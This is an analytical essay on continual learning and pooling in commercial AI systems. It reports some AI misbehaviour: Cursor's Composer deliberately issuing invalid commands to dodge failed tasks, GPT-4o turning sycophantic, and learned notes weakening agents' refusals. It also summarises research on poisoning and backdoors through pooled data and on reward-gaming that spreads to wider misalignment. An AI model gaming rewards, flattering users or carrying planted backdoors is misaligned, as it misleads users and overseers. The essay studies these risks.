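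The version released in September 2025 made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01. If both versions had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, programmers accepted about as many as before and dismissed far fewer, which means the shared model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion.

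Cursor later extended the method to Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that trains a new version on billions of tokens from user sessions as often as every five hours. In a live test, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. Those gains are modest for so much data, and the signal is so noisy that training makes progress only with large batches.

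The reward also had loopholes. Cursor at first discarded attempts with invalid commands, and Composer learned to issue one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Engineers fixed this by counting such attempts as failures. In a shared model, a habit like that reaches every user, though having so many users also makes it easier to spot.

Cursor needs a huge pool of users partly because each acceptance or rejection carries at most one bit. When the partner at the accounting firm explains why a scaffolding deposit is an asset, the explanation contains much more information, and self-distillation can use all of it. Cursor's example therefore doesn't show that every system needs millions of users to learn.

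The pool is also smaller than the traffic suggests. Cursor's *Privacy and data* says that a setting called Privacy Mode bars training on a customer's code and is on by default for teams. With the setting off, the company may train on code, prompts and editor actions, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. Many of the 400 million requests the model handles presumably come from customers whose data the company can't train on.

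SpaceX completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, after Cursor had published these accounts (The Information, *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*). The product became Grok Build at the end of November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Before the renaming, the Composer team was exploring versions tailored to particular organisations, so even the best-known example of pooling was moving some way towards separate learning.

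### Merging changes that customers trained separately

A provider could instead use federated learning, which leaves the records where they are and collects only the changes to the weights. The exclusive-use terms described earlier would require customers' consent for this, but customers who refuse to share their ledgers might agree to share an adapter.

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens to knowledge when a model combines several such changes. Companies often shrink a released model by rounding each weight to one of 16 levels. The paper uses an unusual method that writes new knowledge into the space between those levels, so that rounding the altered model again returns the released file exactly. But the merging experiments have the same structure as pooling across a provider's customers. Several "writers" start from the same model, here a small one with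 1.7 billion weights, and each trains on its own facts. The researchers then merge the changes and test the result on all the writers' facts.

Before the merge, four writers could recall between 49 and 67 percent of their own invented facts. Recall fell to 14 percent after a plain average of their changes, and to 18 percent under the best single-step rule, which keeps only the largest change at each weight. Two established merging methods, TIES and DARE, did slightly worse than that rule.

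Merging reduced recall even when no two writers changed the same weights. Researchers tested this by giving each writer different layers of the network. Two such writers recalled 35 and 39 percent of their facts before the merge, and 23 and 15 percent after it. Researchers call this kind of damage interference. It occurred here because all the invented facts used the same sentence template with different names, and each writer's change responded to the template. Each change shifted the model's predictions on other writers' questions almost as much as on its own writer's questions, with a KL divergence of 5.1 compared with 5.7.

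A single writer trained on all the facts together recalled 56 percent of them, about the same share as the separate writers recalled of their own facts. The loss therefore came from training separately and merging afterwards, not from a lack of room in the model. This is the form of pooling that disturbs data isolation least.

Merging worked much better on real text divided by subject, such as medical facts for one writer and general news for another. During training, the researchers penalised each writer for changing the model's predictions on unrelated text, which cut the shift on other writers' questions by a factor of about ten. Each writer also used only its share of the space between levels, so their combined changes stayed within that space.

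| Facts and method | Two writers | Four writers | Eight writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, before merging | 56% | 57% | |
| Invented facts, one plain average | 26% | 14% | |
| Invented facts, largest change wins | 33% | 18% | |
| Invented facts, averaging in three rounds | 33% | 28% | |
| Real text with the penalty, before merging | 93% | 94% | 94% |
| Real text with the penalty, one sum | 87% | 51% | 2% |
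| Real text, averaging in rounds | 80% | 78% | 27% |

Averaging in rounds brings the writers closer to the constant contact that Hinton's argument depends on. In each round, every writer starts from the same merged model, trains briefly on its own facts and sends in the change. Averaging these changes produces the next starting model. If a merge damages one writer's facts, that writer repairs them in its next round of training. Four writers on real text kept 78 percent after six rounds, compared with 51 percent after one careful sum. The total training was the same, but the writers had to send their changes six times.

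The losses are uneven across writers, which these averages don't show. In the one-step merge of four real-text writers, the two with the most material, 508 and 432 sentences, each kept 56 percent. The writer with 156 sentences kept 3 percent, and the one with 68 kept 24 percent. With eight writers, three rounds of the rule that keeps the largest change preserved 81 percent of all the facts, but at least one writer lost everything. A small dental practice would have reason to worry about merging with a hospital group in this way.

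Averaging over repeated rounds also makes it harder for a writer to withdraw its contribution. If a writer contributes a separate change, that change can be subtracted later, but once several rounds have built on the average, nobody can subtract one writer's part. This is a serious drawback for an accounting firm whose clients may ask it to delete their data.

I would not expect these percentages to carry over to a commercial fleet.

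The model was small, and the test measured recall of isolated facts, which are about the hardest thing to average. A habit that many customers need, such as checking a total before filing a return, would shift their models' weights in similar directions, so averaging should preserve more of it.

Another option is to combine separately trained parts without blending them. *FlexOlmo* (2025) does this with a mixture-of-experts model, in which some layers contain several blocks of weights, called experts, and a router decides which of them handle each token. Each data owner trains an expert on its own closed data and contributes the expert without sharing the data. The experts are then combined with no joint training. In tests with seven specialised collections that stood in for private data, adding the experts gave an average relative improvement of 41 percent over a model trained on public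 text. The combined model also beat earlier merging methods by 10.1 percent, and it outperformed a standard mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data with the same amount of computing.

The router probably explains much of the difference from Liu's results, because it can keep one owner's expert away from another owner's questions. It also makes it easy for an owner to leave, since the model can run without any given expert. But a router can more easily tell apart seven collections on different subjects than the ledgers of a thousand accounting firms, which look much alike. A model with a thousand extra experts would also be very large.

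### Shared notes

Pooling notes avoids the problem of blending weights, because a file can hold two notes side by side. But the notes can still interfere with each other when a model reads them. *Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, combined the six kinds of work in Asawa and colleagues' benchmark with the simulated banking tasks described earlier. Four commercial models did the resulting 398 assignments in shuffled order, with different kinds of memory.

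With one shared history of everything that had happened, the models achieved on average only 1.5 percent of the possible improvement over having no memory. Claude Opus 5 did slightly worse than it had without memory. In another version, a language model assigned each new task to a cluster of similar past work or started a new cluster, which raised the average to 22 percent of the possible improvement. When that language model could also choose among five memory systems for each cluster, the average was 28 percent, at about a third of the cost of the single history.

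Part of this gain may come from the clustered systems having more space, since each cluster had 100,000 tokens of its own while the single history had to fit in 100,000 tokens. But the single history was the best approach in Asawa's tests, where each kind of work came separately, which suggests that mixing kinds of work also hurt performance.

The clusters followed kinds of work, and the experiment had no equivalent of separate customers. A ledger assistant would probably learn more from another firm's ledgers than from its own firm's recruitment emails. But a firm can get the benefit of routing by sorting its own notes by kind of work, without seeing anyone else's. Meta's researchers recommend isolation across security boundaries. They ran the assignments one at a time, so the experiments don't show how well a shared store would work with thousands of agents writing to it at once.

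### When a pool beats a customer's own data

A small statistical model shows when other customers' experience is useful. Suppose M accounting firms use the same provider, and each firm's system forecasts how many days its clients take to pay an invoice. Each firm has records of n paid invoices. Payment times vary around each firm's true average with variance v, and those averages vary across firms with variance s.

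A firm that learns alone uses the average of its own n invoices. Its expected squared error is

error alone = v/n

Now let the provider average all the invoices and give every firm the same forecast. There are Mn invoices, so the noise shrinks to v/(Mn). But the forecast aims at the average of all the firms, and any one firm differs from that average. The firm itself makes up 1/M of the average, so the expected squared difference is s(1 − 1/M), and

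error pooled = v/(Mn) + s(M − 1)/M

Setting the two errors equal gives

(v/n) × (M − 1)/M = s × (M − 1)/M

and therefore n = v/s. With fewer invoices than that, a firm does better with the pooled forecast, and with more it does better alone. M has dropped out, so the break-even point is the same with ten firms as with ten thousand. More members reduce the noise, but they don't make the firms any more alike.

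If v = 100, s = 1 and M = 1,000, individual payments typically differ from their firm's average by ten days, and firms' averages typically differ from the overall average by one day. The break-even point is then 100 invoices.

| Invoices per firm | Error alone | Error of one pooled forecast | Error of the best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.17 |
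| 2,000 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.048 |

The last column uses both kinds of knowledge. If the firm knows the overall average, it can start from that and move towards its own data as invoices accumulate. The best weighting (for bell-shaped variation) gives

error combined = 1 / (n/v + 1/s)

For a firm with 20 invoices, the estimate puts a sixth of the weight on the firm's own data and the rest on the overall average, which cuts the error from 5.0 to 0.83. For a firm with 500 invoices, it puts five-sixths of the weight on the firm's own data, and using the average cuts the error only from 0.20 to 0.17.

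*Model-sharing Games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2021) applies a model of this kind to the question of which pools would be stable if members could leave. When all customers have the same amount of data and the pool produces one shared estimate, the threshold is again v/s. Customers all prefer to stay in the pool if each has less data than that, and to learn alone if each has more. If customers differ in size, a large firm may gain little from a pool that small firms badly need.

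Chen, Zheng, Long and Su (2021) reach a related result for a much wider class of learning problems in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*. Below some threshold of difference between customers, a standard method of federated averaging is as good as any method can be in the worst case, up to a constant factor. Above it, the same is true of purely local training. This is consistent with the table, where the combination always has the lowest error, because the combined error is never less than half the smaller of v/n and s. Using the better of the two simple methods instead of the combination therefore at most doubles the error. The combination helps most at the break-even point, where it halves the error.

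In these terms, local knowledge is knowledge with a large s. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* makes the same point about how an organisation fits together, which "simply can't be stuffed into a shared training run". For a general skill, s is close to zero, so the break-even point is very far off and pooling keeps helping. The Continual-ARC results fit this pattern: sharing an adapter among several users improved performance on unseen puzzles but slightly weakened it on the users' own.

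The model leaves out a good deal. It estimates a single number, so a pooled forecast is a compromise between firms, whereas a large network can store a different answer for each firm and use the right one if it can tell whose ledger it is reading. The model also treats all firms as equally different, although auditors of building companies have more in common with each other than with auditors of charities, and could form a better pool among themselves. Finally, it assumes honest data, which excludes the danger of corruption that the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton has raised about merging minds.

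The model also omits interference, which can reverse one of its conclusions. In the table, firms with the least data gain most from pooling, but in Liu's one-step merges, the writers with the least material lost most. Both can be true because a small customer has the most to gain from general knowledge, while its few local facts are the easiest for a merge to erase. A provider could give such a customer a better base model and leave its notes or adapter alone, which is the combination in the last column.

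### What a customer would lose without a pool

The combined estimate needs the overall average, which can come from any source. A base model already supplies something similar because it was trained on a great deal of text about bookkeeping. The loss from not pooling is therefore the difference between the base model's starting guess and the one a full pool would give.

Suppose the base model's estimate of the overall average is typically off by three days. Its squared error for any one firm is then 9 + 1 = 10, where a full pool would give about 1. If we replace s with 10 in the combined formula, a firm with 20 invoices has an error of 3.3, four times the 0.83 it would have with the pool. With 500 invoices, the error is 0.20 without the pool and 0.17 with it. Blocking the pool therefore mainly hurts customers with little experience of a task.

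Even the first loss shrinks quickly if some customers volunteer. Data from sixty firms with 20 invoices each would estimate the overall average with a squared error of 0.1, since (s + v/n)/60 = 6/60. Another firm with 20 invoices could then forecast with an error of 0.90, nearly as low as if all thousand firms had shared their data. This works only if the volunteers resemble everyone else. If accounting firms agree to share and hospitals refuse, the base model will improve at ledgers but not at discharge letters.

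A few volunteers can't replace a full pool when the lesson is rare. For example, a dangerous drug interaction could turn up in each hospital on average once in fifty years. A thousand hospitals would see about twenty cases a year between them, enough for a shared model to learn the pattern quickly. A hospital that learns alone would have about a 2 percent chance of seeing a case in a given year, and sixty volunteers would see roughly one between them. New kinds of invoice fraud pose the same problem for accountants. More practice on ordinary work doesn't help with these rare cases, so they are probably where isolation does the most harm. A hospital that recognises the interaction can still report it to the provider as feedback, which the contracts allow, and an engineer can add a warning for everyone.

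## Whether the gains would come at once

A hospital might take decades to see a rare drug interaction, but most work repeats far more often. The fourth premise is that, for ordinary work, many customers' systems would improve at about the same time. To test this, we need to distinguish two kinds of jump.

A better base model makes every customer's system more capable on the day it arrives, while a better learning rule makes each system improve faster from then on. With a new learning rule, in the earlier notation, U changes on release day but θ and s stay the same, so a test that day might find no difference.

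Most testing happens around a release, which suits measuring a jump in ability. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote from the CoLLAS research conference, points out that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single model that doesn't change. To measure how fast an AI improves, a tester has to set fresh problems of the same kind several times over a period of weeks and compare the results with those of a wiped copy, like the one in the Continual-ARC experiment.

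### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Two customers of one provider switch on the same learning rule on the same day. Each system can already handle 50 percent of the tasks in a job. With experience it approaches 90 percent, a ceiling that stands for the limits of the base model's reasoning. The percentage it can handle after t weeks is

A(t) = 90 − 40e^(−t/τ)

The time constant, τ (tau), is how long the system takes to close about 63 percent of the gap to its ceiling. In this example, τ is 4 weeks at a customer with plenty of data, such as the accounting firm with its thousand ledgers a week, and 40 weeks at a small customer.

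Although both customers received the same update on the same day, only the data-rich customer would describe the result as a jump. After four weeks, its system handles 75 percent of the tasks, while the small customer's handles 54 percent. After 26 weeks, the figures are 90 and 69 percent.

Now suppose that the provider has many customers of each kind, and that their start dates are spread evenly over 26 weeks. Each customer follows its own curve from its own start date. Up to week 26, the average for customers of one kind is

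average = 50 + (40/26) × [T − τ(1 − e^(−T/τ))]

where T is the number of weeks since the first customer started.

| Weeks since release | Data-rich, same start date | Data-rich, staggered | Small, same start date | Small, staggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 52% | 54% | 50% |
| 13 | 88% | 64% | 61% | 53% |
| 26 | 90% | 84% | 69% | 61% |
| 52 | 90% | 90% | 79% | 75% |

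When all customers start on the same date, the average for data-rich customers at first climbs by 10 points a week. Staggering the start dates keeps that rise to about 1.5 points a week at most. Staggering makes less difference for small customers, lowering their fastest rise from 1 point a week to about 0.7, because their learning was already slower than the rollout. How sudden the change looks across the fleet depends mostly on whichever takes longer, the rollout or the learning.

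The same curve shows why comparing systems on release day could mislead a buyer. If a rival offers a frozen model that handles 60 percent of the tasks from the start, the data-rich customer's learning system overtakes it in eight days and the small customer's in eleven and a half weeks. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* applies this to competition between laboratories, where a company that ships a worse model earlier can use the extra months of experience to improve it.

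A learning rule could raise the level almost immediately if the customer already had records to learn from. The accounting firm has years of corrected ledgers. If its system could train on them before starting work, it would begin partway up the curve. In the example, even a small customer with a year of usable records would start at 79 percent. But old records are probably less useful than new experience, because they usually contain the final ledger without the partner's reason for changing it, and they show people's mistakes, which may differ from the model's.

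### How fast an update can reach everyone

Providers can change a model's behaviour for all its users within days, as OpenAI showed by accident in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users had the old model again by 29 April and that paying users were due to get it later that day.

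About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode. Updates on this scale were routine, as OpenAI had made five major ones to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year.

Pooled feedback probably helped make OpenAI's model sycophantic. An update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked good alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have done the harm in combination. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

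OpenAI's usual checks didn't stop the release. The model did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy.

The episode is good evidence of how quickly an update can reach users, but weaker evidence about learning, because the update changed the model's behavior directly rather than its ability to learn. OpenAI did the training beforehand, many users' ratings shaped one model, and people could notice the flattery in their first conversation. A learning rule could reach users just as quickly but have a much smaller visible effect at first. By the fourth day, when OpenAI began its rollback, the data-rich customer in the invented example would have gone from 50 to 55 percent and the small one from 50 to 51. A provider that watched for two days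 might see nothing unusual.

Withdrawing a faulty learning rule would also take more work. The provider could reinstall the old rule in a day, but each customer would still have the weights and notes that the faulty rule had produced. To remove them, somebody would have to restore an earlier copy of each customer's system, which would also erase any useful lessons it had learned since.

Business customers are less likely than ChatGPT's users to all start on the same day, because they have to switch on training and memory themselves. Microsoft is admitting customers to Frontier Tuning in groups, and after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would sometimes let volunteers test a model before launch. Customers would therefore probably get weight-level learning at different times.

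If a new base model is better at writing and using notes, every customer that already has memory switched on could get the improvement at once. Performance might even jump on the model's first day, because it could make better use of the notes the customer has already stored.

### Reasons to expect a sudden change

In his June 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel predicted "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once they could learn continually. He argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small efficiencies with practice. Models that can't learn this way can do many parts of a job but can't work as employees. Patel guessed that if AI progress stopped at its mid-2025 level, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

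A system's value to a customer can jump even if its capability improves gradually. An accounting firm may gain little from a system while a person still has to recheck every ledger, and a great deal once that is no longer necessary. Suppose a customer reorganises its work only when the system handles 85 percent of the tasks. In the invented example, the data-rich customer reaches that level in about 8 weeks and the small one in about 83. Each customer would see its benefits arrive abruptly, but almost a year and a half apart. Patel's prediction could therefore hold for each firm without the fourth premise holding for the fleet.

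A second argument is that the hard parts may already exist. Models contain far more knowledge than any person has, and they learn quickly within a session. If all they lack is a dependable way to retain what they learn, adding one could make them much more capable in a short time.

In reply to Patel's essay, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a human brain does perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. He expected training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon, which is equivalent to more than 3,000 lifetimes. If a model could match the best human learners while using about as much computing as a brain, he wrote, the result would be vastly superhuman almost immediately. He took this as a reason to think that AI systems won't do both, and will either stay less efficient than people at learning from examples or need much more computing per example. In the second case, he noted, the rise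 to superintelligence might be less rapid.

Technical obstacles can also disappear quickly. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin wrote that the lack of continual learning felt like a limitation that is "true until one day someone discovers a magic trick". His example was the use of reinforcement learning to train a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before an answer. Patel counted two years between OpenAI's launch of GPT-4 and its release of o1, its first model of this type, and took the delay as a sign that even simple ideas are slow to put into practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, replying in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thought most of that time was spent finding the idea and committing to it, and that the work took only about four months once people knew it would succeed.

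Mowshowitz's version fits a field where researchers can't tell how close they are to success until they succeed. But even if a method takes four months to implement, each customer's system can still take a year to benefit from it. Buterin's trick would make U improve sooner, but it would not determine how fast θ and s change afterwards.

### Reasons to expect a gradual one

Patel didn't expect the discontinuity to come in a single product launch. Laboratories have strong reasons to release any innovation quickly, so he predicted "a broken early version of continual learning" well before anything that learns like a person. Six months later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he compared the problem to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. GPT-3 showed in 2020 how powerful this could be, and developers have been improving it since. Patel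 expected a first version of continual learning in 2026 and thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

Early versions make the later jump smaller because they deliver some of the gains first. Suppose that in the invented example, ordinary notes have already raised the data-rich customer from 50 to 70 percent before the new learning rule arrives. Only 20 points remain to be gained, and the fastest possible rise falls from 10 points a week to 5. Notes may also keep improving with every base model. A newer model can rewrite the old notes more compactly and use them better, so the firm's system would improve a little with each release and might never improve sharply in a single month.

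Mowshowitz made a similar case from a more optimistic position. He thought that memory, adapters and other incremental tricks could address many of Patel's complaints, especially about learning a person's preferences. Patel had drawn a comparison with students who try to learn the saxophone from one another's notes. Mowshowitz replied that an AI, unlike the students, can read millions of tokens of notes, write its own tools, and restart from exactly the same state as many times as it likes. He wrote that the solution might be "One Weird Trick (okay, maybe 10 working together)" and would probably not look much like human learning. He was inclined to bet against Patel's dates. If ten tricks are needed, they will probably arrive one at a time, which would make progress both earlier and smoother than Patel expected.

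The world outside the model can also slow the gains. Ilya Sutskever told Patel in an interview that the speed of growth is hard to predict because the world is very big and its parts move at different speeds. He expected countries with friendlier rules to grow faster. He also thought that any plan would have to include gradual release, even a plan to build superintelligence directly.

Gains would also come at different speeds within a single customer. If the accounting firm files a tax return in January and the tax authority questions it in July, the firm's AI can't learn from that question before July, whatever learning method it uses. If the firm closes a client's books once a year, the AI gets one chance a year to learn how that client's year-end works, although it may get a thousand chances a week to practise routine entries. Some of these speeds depend far more on the calendar than on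 the AI. The same would be true in a hospital, which can check an insurance code the same day but might wait weeks to learn whether a discharge letter left something out.

Competition would spread the ability to learn across providers, but not all at once. Patel argued in December 2025 that once one laboratory made some progress, others would be able to tell from its product roughly how the method worked, and would soon copy and improve on it. The ability would then reach more customers than any single provider serves, but when each customer got it would depend on when their provider caught up.

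### Forecasts for 2026

Some people at Anthropic expected a solution soon. In August 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", Transformer reported. Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the field was three to five big papers away.

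Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Google's Nested Learning was probably just making the model forget a little less. Liu thought human-level learning would require a system to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and absorb the answer without overwriting what it already knew. Behrouz, the *Nested Learning* paper's lead author, also doubted that his results were enough.

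The longer forecasts differ mainly over whether AI will speed up the research. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn white-collar jobs as easily as a person by 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave the same odds for the end of 2028. He expected AI systems to become superhuman programmers first and then accelerate the rest of the research, so that an advance otherwise expected in 2032 would arrive years sooner. Patel finds it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build that ability. In Kokotajlo's scenario, though, the early systems only have to speed up ordinary research.

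By early December 2026, Douglas's forecast had less than a month left, and no large provider had announced a satisfying solution. The products described earlier keep notes or train a customer's model in separate rounds. In August, Patel still wrote that continual learning didn't work yet. Patel's forecast of a partial version in 2026 fits these products better than Douglas's does. Amodei's remark is harder to judge because he gave no date, and a laboratory could have a better method that it hasn't released.

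Two benchmarks from July 2026 measure rates of improvement directly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes one of them in *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. A model plays the same board game repeatedly and keeps notes between games. Epoch chose the game because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. Epoch's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found little evidence that models learned from experience. The models showed no improvement across 30 games and scored far below expert humans.

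By October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was getting a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned. These scores show how quickly a new model can raise the level of play. They aren't by themselves evidence that the model learns faster from game to game, because a strong enough player might spot the card in its first game.

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* found much more learning. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, gave agents 134 realistic tasks and at least 12 hours to work on each. Average performance closely followed a curve that is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic scale. Progress on such a curve starts slowly, and near the top each further gain takes several times as long as the one before. Learning speed doubled about every three months across successive generations of models.

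The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they test different kinds of learning. An EdgeBench agent spends many hours on one task and can try something, see what happens and adjust. A player in Epoch's test has to carry lessons from one game to the next through its notes. The accounting firm needs its system to do both, but moving from one client's ledger to another's is more like Epoch's test.

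If the doubling carried over to work that lasts for months, which EdgeBench didn't test, it would matter most to small customers. Suppose the small customer's time constant starts at 40 weeks and halves every 13 weeks as the provider sends out better learning rules. Its system would then reach 80 percent by week 26, compared with 69 percent under the original rule. The gains would build up over many updates rather than come in a single jump, and after a year the small customer's system would be almost level with the data-rich customer's, with both close to the ceiling.

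The fourth premise is therefore doubtful if "about the same time" means the same week or month, but reasonable if it means the same year. Customers with plenty of repetitive work and quick feedback could improve a great deal within two or three months of switching on a good learning rule. If they started within half a year of one another, most would make large gains within the same year. Small customers, and those whose work takes months to show results, would probably improve later unless learning rules kept getting faster.

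## How the risks differ between separate learners and one merged model

If someone develops a good learning rule, many customers could have far more capable systems within a year, with or without pooling, but pooling would change the risks. If each customer's system learned separately, a provider with 10,000 customers would end up with 10,000 systems that had diverged from one another. If the provider fully pooled what they learned, it would have a single model.

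| | Separate learners | One merged model |
|---|---|---|
| How capable can one system become? | As capable as the base model and one customer's work allow, which is a lot at a very large customer | It could combine the skills of every job that customers do |
| How do failures spread? | Through the shared base model and learning rule | Through the same two routes, and also from one customer's experience to everybody |
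| Does good behaviour survive learning? | Systems share some drift, and each adds its own | Unusual drift partly averages out, but common drift remains |
| Who can check? | The customer, and the provider where it has access, across thousands of systems | The provider, on one model that may change every few hours |

### How capable one system could become

No separate learner would become the model Patel describes, which has learned every job. Such a model is hard to build because lessons interfere with each other, but a provider with good enough methods could get a long way towards it.

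Suppose a security company uses its instances to test clients' networks for weaknesses, and they become much better at breaking in after a year. A merged model would make that skill available to all 10,000 customers, and the provider would have to rely on refusals and monitoring to keep criminals from using it. If the company's system learned alone, the skill would stay with the company.

A system that learns separately is limited to its customer's work, but some customers do almost every kind of office work. A single contract with a national government might cover the work of lawyers, doctors, engineers and tax inspectors. AI companies also use their own models to write code and run experiments. A system that learned only from that work would get better at building AI, the skill that speeds up everything else in the *AI 2027* scenario. Rules that keep customers' data apart don't restrict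 this, because the company is learning from its own work.

### Flaws that separate learners share

Patel expects AI minds to become more diverse as they learn from different experience. According to *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, there are now fewer than five prominent ones, and they resemble each other because they learned from roughly the same data. More diversity would make it less likely that all the systems fail together, though separate learners would still have much in common.

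Separate learners can share weaknesses because they start from the same weights. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models inherit their base model's weakness to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Even models with different weights tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this tendency was stronger among larger models and among models from the same company.

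An AI is less useful for checking another AI's work if both make the same mistakes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for when agents built on one model all fail on the same input, and their agreement makes the wrong answer look reliable. If the accounting firm's system prepares accounts and a bank's system from the same provider reviews them for a loan, the bank's system may miss the same errors that the accounting firm's system missed.

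A learning rule can also create a flaw that the base model didn't have. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven models collect notes from harmless tasks, such as navigating websites and doing simulated household chores. The models' weights never changed. On all three benchmarks of harmful requests, every model carried out more of the requests with the notes than without them. The share of harmful browser tasks carried out rose from 17 to 23 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 37 to 50 percent for GPT-4o.

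When the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, the rates stayed close to their original levels, so the content of the notes caused the change. The notes were almost entirely about how to get things done, and reading them made the agents more likely to act and less likely to refuse. The seven models came from four developers and no agent saw another's notes, yet the same way of learning pushed them all in the same direction. A provider that shipped this way of learning could weaken refusals at the accounting firm and the hospital in the same month without moving any data.

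Suppose each of the 10,000 systems has a 1 percent chance of a serious fault this year. The expected number of faults is 100, whether or not the faults are independent. If they are independent, the actual number will almost certainly be between 70 and 130. If they all come from one shared flaw, there is a 99 percent chance of no faults and a 1 percent chance of 10,000. A hospital whose systems fail can send patients to a neighbour, unless every hospital's systems fail on the same day.

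Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think people worry too much about this kind of uniformity. They doubt that using one algorithm everywhere for decisions such as hiring and lending makes it more likely that the same people will be rejected everywhere. They may be right about hiring, where a rejected applicant suffers much the same harm however many others the algorithm rejects. Their conclusion is less reassuring about faults that people have to repair, because a provider can repair a hundred damaged systems much faster than ten thousand.

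### Corruption and poisoning through a pool

Separate learners can pick up bad lessons too. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that gave learning agents a mix of malicious and harmless tasks. In all 21 configurations, the agents stored something unsafe, and in 15 of them it caused harm in a new session. But if the accounting firm's system learns something harmful from a fraudulent invoice, data isolation keeps the lesson inside the firm.

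Pooling removes the separation between learners, which is why Richard Sutton expects corruption to become a serious problem. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he imagined an AI that sends a copy of itself to study Indonesia, or to learn a new game, and then takes in what the copy has learned. He warned that this information might contain viruses or hidden goals, and that absorbing it could be "your destruction rather than your increment in knowledge". He wasn't sure that an AI could reabsorb a copy that had changed a great deal. If it can, he thinks it will need a new kind of cybersecurity.

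Sutton's copies might go wrong by accident, whereas Patel worries about users who plant backdoors deliberately. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker who could only write prompts and rate the answers could change small models that later trained on everyone's ratings. A few hundred interactions were enough to make the models assert invented facts or write less secure code, and their general test scores barely changed. In one of the main experiments, though, the attacker supplied a tenth of the training examples, a far larger share than one customer among 10,000 would normally supply.

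Pooling data from honest customers with data from a dishonest one may strengthen the dishonest customer's influence. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where adding ordinary data had this kind of effect. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the same model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists that the original model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

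Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the first 5,000 lists, the name and the number task always appear together, so nothing in the data shows which of them goes with German. Training takes the easier path and links German to the number task, which has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists have the same task without the German influence, and that leaves only the name to explain it. Their simple statistical model gives the share of the trait that the copy picks up as

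T = 1 / (1 + k/P + k/(a + rC))

P is the number of poisoned examples, C is the number of clean ones, and r measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and k represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name. The paper's illustration uses a = 50 and k = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, T is 1/31.3, or about 3 percent. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises T to 1/1.315, or 76 percent.

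The effect also occurred with behaviour that matters more than language. Some training examples showed a model gaming a task's grading after being told that only the grade mattered. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7 percent of unrelated questions when given the same instruction. When clean examples made up four-fifths of the training set, the figure was 15.7 percent.

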